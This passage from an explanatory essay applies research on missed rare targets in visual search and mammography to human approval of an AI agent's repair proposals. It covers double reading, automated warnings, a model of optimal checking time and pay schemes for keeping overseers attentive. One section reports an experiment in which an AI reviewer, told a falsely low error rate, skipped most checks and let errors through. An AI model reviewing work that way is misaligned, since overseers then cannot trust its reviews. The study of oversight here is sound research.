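These experiments tested the same person twice. Two people may have different habits and knowledge, which would make their misses overlap less.

#### Pairs in the laboratory

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips say that working in pairs reduced misses only slightly, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists it among the remedies that failed.

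Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips got a much better result. They trained students to find a cancerous mass in mammograms, then showed them 1,000 images, 20 of which contained one, and a shorter set in which half did. Students could correct slips with the Escape key. In one experiment, the students in each of 12 pairs shared a screen and agreed on each answer. In another, the two students in each of 12 pairs worked in separate rooms, and the researchers counted a mass as found if either student reported it.

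Students working alone missed a larger share of the masses when masses were rare. Pairs at the same screen showed no reliable low-prevalence effect. In the separate-room experiment, no pair missed a mass at either prevalence. False alarms averaged 1.1% across all conditions in both experiments.

The two arrangements seem to have helped in different ways. Students at the same screen became better at distinguishing masses from healthy tissue. Those in separate rooms didn't, but their combined criterion was less strict because one student's report of a mass was enough.

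The students also didn't search detectably faster when they knew someone else would read the same images than when they worked alone. Faster searching could have been a sign of carelessness.

One possible reason for the conflict with the 2007 result is that Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips let people correct slips. If a pair gives a single joint answer, a second person can't fully protect against the first person pressing the wrong key. Another possible reason is that the mass was easier to find than a weapon in a cluttered bag. The researchers say it was relatively easy, and every image with a cancer used the same mass. Errors on easy targets tend to be random, and a second reader helps most with random errors.

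#### Pairs in hospitals

Radiologists' misses overlap much more. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists worked in various pairs and discussed the cases they disagreed on. A single reader found 63.9% of cancers on average, and a pair found 68.6%. If their misses had been independent, pairs would have found about 87%. By the same formula as before, the overlap was about 0.80.

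Some of that overlap was unavoidable. The missed cancers included ones found between screenings, and a few of these may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram. An approval queue could also contain faults that neither the agent nor the engineers can see evidence of.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second radiologist didn't know what the first had decided. Across 99,013 screenings, the second reading raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698. It also raised the number of healthy women called back from 2,312 to 2,842, which is between six and seven more false alarms for each extra cancer.

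The table shows what these overlaps would mean for two reviewers who each miss 30% of targets.

| Overlap between misses | Both miss | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 91% |
| 0.20 (isolated letters) | 13% | 87% |
| 0.30 (crowded letters) | 15% | 85% |
| 0.80 (radiologists) | 26% | 74% |
| 1 (the same misses) | 30% | 70% |

#### Two engineers on call

The approver in the invented queue approved 978 of 1,000 proposals, including eight faulty ones. A second engineer with the same 40% miss rate would then review those 978. If the two engineers' misses were independent, the second would catch about five of the eight faults, or one for about every 200 reviews. With an overlap of 0.80, the second engineer would catch only about one. Either way, the second engineer would also block about ten more sound repairs.

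Two engineers who read the same summary from the agent could easily miss the same faults. If the summary omits the replication lag, both have to think of it unprompted. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, which is another reason not to expect the engineers' misses to be independent.

A team could try to reduce the overlap by having the second engineer look at the alert and monitoring pages before reading the agent's diagnosis or the first engineer's decision. It could also choose a second engineer with different knowledge, such as a database specialist for failovers. Showing the two engineers the proposals in different orders probably wouldn't help. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips had some pairs read 1,000 mammograms in opposite orders, in case people became less alert towards the end, and it made no difference.

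Despite these limits, a good second reader is hard to replace. Chen and Howe found that catch trials didn't improve sensitivity over double screening.

### Marking suspicious places

Waking a second engineer for every proposal takes a lot of staff time, so a team might use software to look for faults instead. Radiologists have used similar software, called computer-aided detection, for decades. It marks areas of an image that may contain cancer, and the radiologist decides whether they do.

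In *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Gilbert and colleagues compared one reader using CAD software with two readers without it, on mammograms from 28,204 women. Both methods found about seven cancers per 1,000 women. The reader with software called back 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers, or about 140 more women in a group of that size. The mammograms were from 2006 and 2007, so the trial is weak evidence of how accurate newer software would be.

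The marks can also make people worse at finding what the software misses. Kunar, Watson and colleagues gave students mammograms in which some marks were deliberately wrong or missing. Correct marks reduced misses. But when a mammogram showed a mass and the mark was misplaced or missing, students missed more masses than they did without the software. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, in which people let the marks replace their own search.

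A software check on repairs could have the same problem. Suppose an approver misses 30% of faults without any warnings. With warnings, the approver misses 10% of the faults that the software flags but 60% of those it doesn't, because the approver takes the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. If the software flags 75% of faults, the overall miss rate falls to 22.5%. If it flags only half of them, the miss rate rises to 35%. With these invented numbers, the software has to flag more than 60% of faults to reduce misses.

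#### When to show the marks

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether people rely less on the marks if they search the image first. The students read 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The marks were in the right place for 60 of the cancers and in the wrong place for 20, and the other 20 had no mark. A quarter of the healthy images also had a mark.

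In the first experiment, the marks either appeared with the image or were available on request after the student had given a first answer.

| When the marks were available | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 26% | 30% |
| On request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |

Students who could choose whether to see the marks asked for them on only 34% of trials. They weren't reliably more likely to ask when a cancer was present, so they didn't seem to know when they needed help. Many answered in under a fifth of a second, too fast to have searched the image. In both conditions, students missed cancers most often when there was no mark, even more often than when the mark was in the wrong place.

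In the second experiment, the students always answered once before seeing the marks and again afterward. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared with the image, especially when the marks were in the wrong place, and their false alarms didn't increase.

For an approval queue, this suggests asking the engineer for a provisional decision first, then showing any automated warnings and asking for a final decision. Every proposal would need two answers, which would slow down urgent repairs. Showing warnings only when the engineer requests them would save time, but most engineers might never ask. The agent that proposed the fix would probably repeat its mistakes, so the warnings should come from something that doesn't depend on its reasoning, such as a simple program that reads the replication lag.

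Looking first has a possible drawback. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image on their first look when they knew computer marks would follow. An engineer who expects a warning after the provisional decision might likewise click Approve without opening the monitoring page. The final decision would then depend on whether the software had caught the fault.

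## Is checking worth the effort when faults are rare, and do incentives help?

In Lijo's model of checking, even an ideal approver misses a larger share of faults when they are rarer. The model also gives the best length for each check. It builds on search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

### How long should an approver check?

Suppose a proposal contains a fault, and the approver looks for it steadily without knowing where it is likely to be. In the model, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

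1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, the approver finds 63% of faults within 5 minutes and 86% within 10, so each extra minute finds fewer than the one before.

Let q be the prevalence of faulty proposals, R the minutes it takes to repair a fault that the approver catches, and c the minutes of trouble that an escaped fault causes. The approver wants to keep the average cost of a proposal as low as possible:

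V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c × e^(−V/κ)]

Catching a fault saves c − R minutes. After V minutes of checking, one more minute therefore saves an average of about (q(c − R)/κ) × e^(−V/κ) minutes of trouble. The approver should stop when that saving falls to one minute, which happens at

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

The break-even prevalence is q†. If faults are rarer than this, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the effort, so the best policy is not to check. If the prevalence q is higher than q†, the approver checks for V minutes and the miss rate is e^(−V/κ), which equals q†/q.

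In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. At 2% prevalence, the first minute of checking saves about 2.4 minutes of trouble, and the saving falls to one minute after 4.3 minutes. These are the results at several prevalences:

| Prevalence of faults | Best checking time | Miss rate | Escaped faults per 1,000 | Average cost per proposal | Average cost without checking |
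|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 4% | 8.5 | 22.8 min | 120 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5% | 8.5 | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 42% | 8.5 | 9.5 min | 12 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 8.5 | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 | 3 min | 3 min |

The last two columns show how much time checking saves. When 10% of proposals are faulty, it saves about 42 minutes per proposal. At 2%, it saves only 2.5 minutes, and at 1%, almost nothing.

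These results depend heavily on the costs. Here is what happens at 2% prevalence when one thing changes:

| Change | Best checking time | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 min | 42% |
| An escaped fault costs 6,000 minutes instead of 600 | 15.9 min | 4% |
| Clearer evidence halves κ to 2.5 minutes | 3.9 min | 21% |
| Waiting customers double the cost of each minute of checking | 0.8 min | 85% |

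It may be worth spending 15 minutes checking a failover that could lose customer orders, but a restart that would waste a minute at worst may not need a check. Making evidence easier to find halves the miss rate here and slightly shortens the check. The last row is an addition to Lijo's model, which counts only the worker's own time while checking. During an outage, a long check also keeps customers waiting, so even a careful approver could have good reason to hurry.

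### When the formula fails

The model assumes that a proposal contains at most one fault that matters, that repairs work, and that the approver never raises a false alarm. It also assumes that the approver knows the true fault rate and decides in advance how long to check.

Some of these assumptions make little difference. For example, if the approver stops checking as soon as they find a fault, the faults missed under the best policy make up 0.84% of all proposals at 2% prevalence and 0.77% at 10%, both close to the original 0.85%.

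Whether faults get easier or harder to find during the check matters more. When Lijo tried versions where this difficulty changed, the formula for the best checking time no longer held, and the share of escaped faults changed with prevalence.

The lagging replica is an extreme case, because an engineer who knows the danger doesn't have to search for it. Suppose reading the replication lag takes one minute and always reveals the problem. If more than one failover in 590 involves a lagging replica, the check is worth doing at the original costs, and an ideal approver would read the lag before every failover and miss none of these faults. The 42% miss rate applies to open-ended searches, where nobody knows in advance what might be wrong. More time won't help if the evidence is on a page the approver can't open.

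Approvers also have to estimate the fault rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, a team would need to audit 352 proposals of the same kind and find no faults. The audits would have to be thorough, because ordinary checks that miss 42% of faults could easily find none even if the true rate were above 0.85%.

### Trusting the agent too much

Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time, but its approver believes it is wrong only 1% of the time. The approver checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and misses 85% of the faults instead of 8.5%. Despite the shorter checks, the mistaken belief adds an average of 33.5 minutes per proposal once the missed faults are included.

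An approver who underestimates the fault rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per proposal, as long as they still do some checking. The same formula covers overestimates, with m below 1. An approver who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so too much suspicion wastes less time than too little. But underestimating matters less when faults really are rare. At 2% prevalence, an approver who stops checking altogether loses only the 2.5 minutes that checking would have saved.

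*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI affect their effort, and therefore whether a better AI improves the combined results of human and AI. It cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. An approver who rarely checks would have the same difficulty, because checking is the main way to find out that the agent errs more than expected.

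#### A test with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested how too much trust affects an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed short financial briefs that a smaller model had drafted from company filings. Each brief contained nine figures, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs.

The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time and needed nine lookups to check everything. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check would therefore take 27 minutes and be worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

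The reviewer roughly followed this arithmetic when Lijo told it the true error rate. At 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked every line. It seldom checked only some of the lines, although under the formula checking should increase gradually with the error rate. Partial checks would have helped somewhat, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

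Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. It made about 7 fewer lookups per brief, out of a possible 9, than when it was told the true rate. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none before, so the reviewer missed three-quarters of the errors. Using the times given in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of trouble per brief.

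The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that would have exposed it, so errors escaped only when it looked up no such line. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

This experiment shows nothing directly about people, because the model was told the costs in its instructions and mostly did the calculation they implied. A person has to guess the costs, gets tired, and may ignore a stated error rate after watching the agent succeed 50 times. The experiment still gives a team that uses AI reviewers a reason to be careful about what it tells the reviewers, since an agent's advertised error rate might be accurate on average but ten times too low for the team's own databases.

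### Paying people to check

In the model, the approver cares about all the trouble an escaped fault causes, but in practice other people often bear most of it. Suppose an escaped fault causes 600 minutes of trouble and the approver expects to deal with only 100 of them. An approver who considered only those 100 minutes would have a break-even prevalence of 5/90, or 5.6%, and wouldn't check an agent that is wrong 2% of the time.

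An employer could try to close this gap with pay. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm might respond by delaying its use of the AI, relying on it alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

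A simple example shows why the cost rises. Suppose an engineer wants $5 for the effort of checking a proposal properly, and a proper check catches 80% of faults. The company pays a bonus whenever a proposal turns out well. Checking raises the chance of a good result by 0.8q, so the bonus has to be at least $5/(0.8q) to make the effort worthwhile:

| Prevalence of faults | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
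|---|---|
| 10% | $62.50 |
| 2% | $312.50 |
| 0.2% | $3,125 |

The company would pay this bonus for nearly every proposal, because nearly every proposal turns out well whether or not anyone checks it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort catches more of the AI's errors. The employer can't see the effort and pays according to whether the final answers are right. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, and the worker cares only about average pay and effort, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/q.

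Checking a random sample of the answers doesn't solve the problem, because errors are just as rare in the sample. More complicated pay rules might cost less, but Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. For a worker who cares only about average pay, their lower limit on the required pay grows with the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the error rate. When q falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/q grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples, so the best possible rule might be much cheaper than a simple bonus.

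#### Ways around the paradox

Yin and colleagues propose a paid form of probe trial. The employer makes the AI's answer wrong in a known share of tasks and pays the worker a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the example above, if 5% of proposals contained planted errors, a bonus of $125 for each one caught would be enough to make checking worth the effort. The company would pay an average of $5 per proposal, however rarely the agent erred.

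The bonus makes realistic fakes even more important, because engineers who could recognize the fakes could collect every bonus and check nothing else.

A company could also pay only when an engineer catches a real fault. At 2% prevalence, a bonus of $312.50 per fault would again cost an average of $5 per proposal. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers pay that depends only on whether the final result was right. But someone would have to establish that each rejected repair was faulty, which is difficult when the repair never ran. Engineers would also have a reason to reject anything doubtful, since they would lose nothing by blocking a sound repair.

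The Wharton article suggests changing the job as well as the pay. It recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. If a team knew that its agent made its mistakes in failovers, an approver could concentrate on those and check routine restarts only lightly.

These models leave out other reasons to check. An engineer may take pride in the service, or want to avoid another call at 3 a.m. if a bad repair fails. The Wharton article says that professional norms alone can't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, but this conclusion comes from a theory of incentives and needs testing on people.

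Some evidence from people points the same way. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with an AI's help. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI were more alert and critical. Spending less time could be sensible with a better AI, as in Lijo's model, but following it blindly suggests that some recruiters relied on it too much.

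### Rewards for finding rare targets

*Homo economicus in visual search* (Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona, 2009) is the most encouraging picture-search experiment on whether rewards help people find rare targets. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) report in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that larger rewards for correct detections restored people's performance on rare targets. In one effective reward scheme, people lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm, and gained more for finding a target than for correctly saying there was none. This fits the earlier formula for the best criterion, which falls when the penalty for a miss rises.

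However, Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite two experiments, by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist, in which rarity had a much stronger influence than reward. Clark and Gilchrist suggest that finding a target is satisfying in itself. If so, people may prefer to look for common targets because they find them more often.

Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested whether larger rewards for the rarest targets would help people find them. In each of their experiments, 36 people searched online for three household objects, such as a kettle, a helmet and a radio. Half the displays contained one of the three. The most common object accounted for 70% of these targets, the next for 20% and the rarest for 10%.

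In one experiment, people earned 7 points for finding the rarest object, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the most common. In another, every object was worth 2 points. The points were entries in a lottery for £25, and people earned them only if they answered correctly within a second.

People missed the rarest object most often in both experiments, but unequal rewards made the difference smaller. According to the statistical models, the odds of missing the rarest object were about 7.4 times those of missing the most common one when rewards were equal, and about 3.8 times when they were unequal. Odds here are misses per target found, so these figures aren't ratios of miss rates.

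Hadjipanayi and colleagues set the rewards so that the rarest and most common objects were worth the same on average, 0.7 points (10% × 7 points and 70% × 1 point). The effect of rarity remained, although it should have disappeared if people had followed these averages exactly. People therefore seem to have given more weight to how often an object appeared than to how much it was worth.

The comparison between the two experiments was exploratory, and different people took part in each. The rewards were also small. Because half of all displays contained a target, the results apply more to a queue where one kind of fault is rare and others are common than to one where every kind is rare. A team could use a similar reward to draw attention to failovers that lose data, but these results give no reason to expect the reward to cancel the effect of their rarity.

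### Pledges, warnings and appeals

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tried cheaper methods in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Each of their five experiments used groups of 20 people without medical training, who searched 500 images for a target and could correct their previous answer. The target was a letter T in one experiment and a cancerous mass in a mammogram in the other four, and it appeared in 20 of the images (4%).

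The table gives each change in units of standard deviations, compared with a group that didn't get the same treatment. "No clear change" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| What people were told or asked to do | Target | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told falsely that they missed more than most people | Cancer | Fell by 1.63 | Rose by 1.29 |
| Told falsely that they missed fewer than most people | Cancer | No clear change | No clear change |
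| Told falsely that they made more of both errors than most people | Cancer | No clear change | Rose by 1.03 |
| Signed a pledge to do their best | Letter T | Fell by 0.79 | No clear change |
| Signed the same pledge | Cancer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Read an emotional appeal about the importance of the task | Cancer | Fell by 0.87 | No clear change |

Falsely criticizing people for misses had the largest effect, but it mostly made them more willing to report a cancer, as in earlier false-feedback work. Criticizing people for both misses and false alarms was worse, because they raised more false alarms, even though they had been told they were already raising too many, and didn't find reliably more cancers.

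People's own reports of their effort were misleading. In the first experiment, participants told they were doing well rated their effort 4.5 out of 5 on average, while those told they were doing badly rated theirs 3.8. But the second group missed fewer cancers and took longer to decide that an image was clear. A team that asks its engineers how hard they are checking could be misled in the same way.

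The pledge may have worked with letters because searching for a T is otherwise pointless. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people searching for cancer were already motivated, so the pledge added little. But people who signed the pledge also read a paragraph explaining why finding rare targets matters, while the other group read nothing. The paragraph could have caused the improvement on its own.

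The emotional appeal is more promising, because people who read it found more cancers without a detectable rise in false alarms. They read that missing a cancer could delay treatment and that their work might help save lives. They then took longer to decide that an image was clear and were more willing to report a cancer. The comparison group read a factual description of breast screening, so reading about the subject can't explain the difference.

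An on-call team could tell engineers about an approved failover that lost customer orders. This would be truthful and take little effort, but the laboratory session was short, and an engineer who heard the same story every month might stop paying attention. Engineers may also already know the risks well enough, as Kunar and colleagues suspect is true of people who search for cancer.

Despite the paper's title, these experiments can't show whether the low-prevalence effect shrank, because every group searched at 4% prevalence. The pledge and the appeal might have reduced misses just as much if targets had been common.

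### Does being watched help?

Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, did compare rare and common targets. One hundred students looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. In one session, two video cameras recorded them, and the experimenter told them that a stranger would analyse the recordings. In the other session, there were no cameras. These are the results for the 97 students in the analysis:

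| Prevalence | Miss rate, filmed | Miss rate, not filmed | False alarm rate, filmed | False alarm rate, not filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 0.22% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 0.45% | 0.37% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Students missed slightly fewer targets when the cameras were there, though the reduction only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Their criterion was a little lower, but their false alarms and their ability to tell tools from other objects did not change reliably.

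Filming seems to have reduced misses slightly at every prevalence but left most or all of the low-prevalence effect in place. The miss rate was about 25 percentage points higher at 2% prevalence than at 50% with cameras, and 27 points higher without them. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.70). Miyazaki writes that filming reduced the low-prevalence effect without eliminating it, but these results don't support the claim of a reduction.

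For an approver, the closest equivalent to the cameras would be knowing that a colleague will later read the record of what the approver opened before clicking Approve. If this lowered the miss rate by the same 2.7 percentage points, a team with 20 faulty proposals per 1,000 would catch about one more fault per 2,000 proposals.
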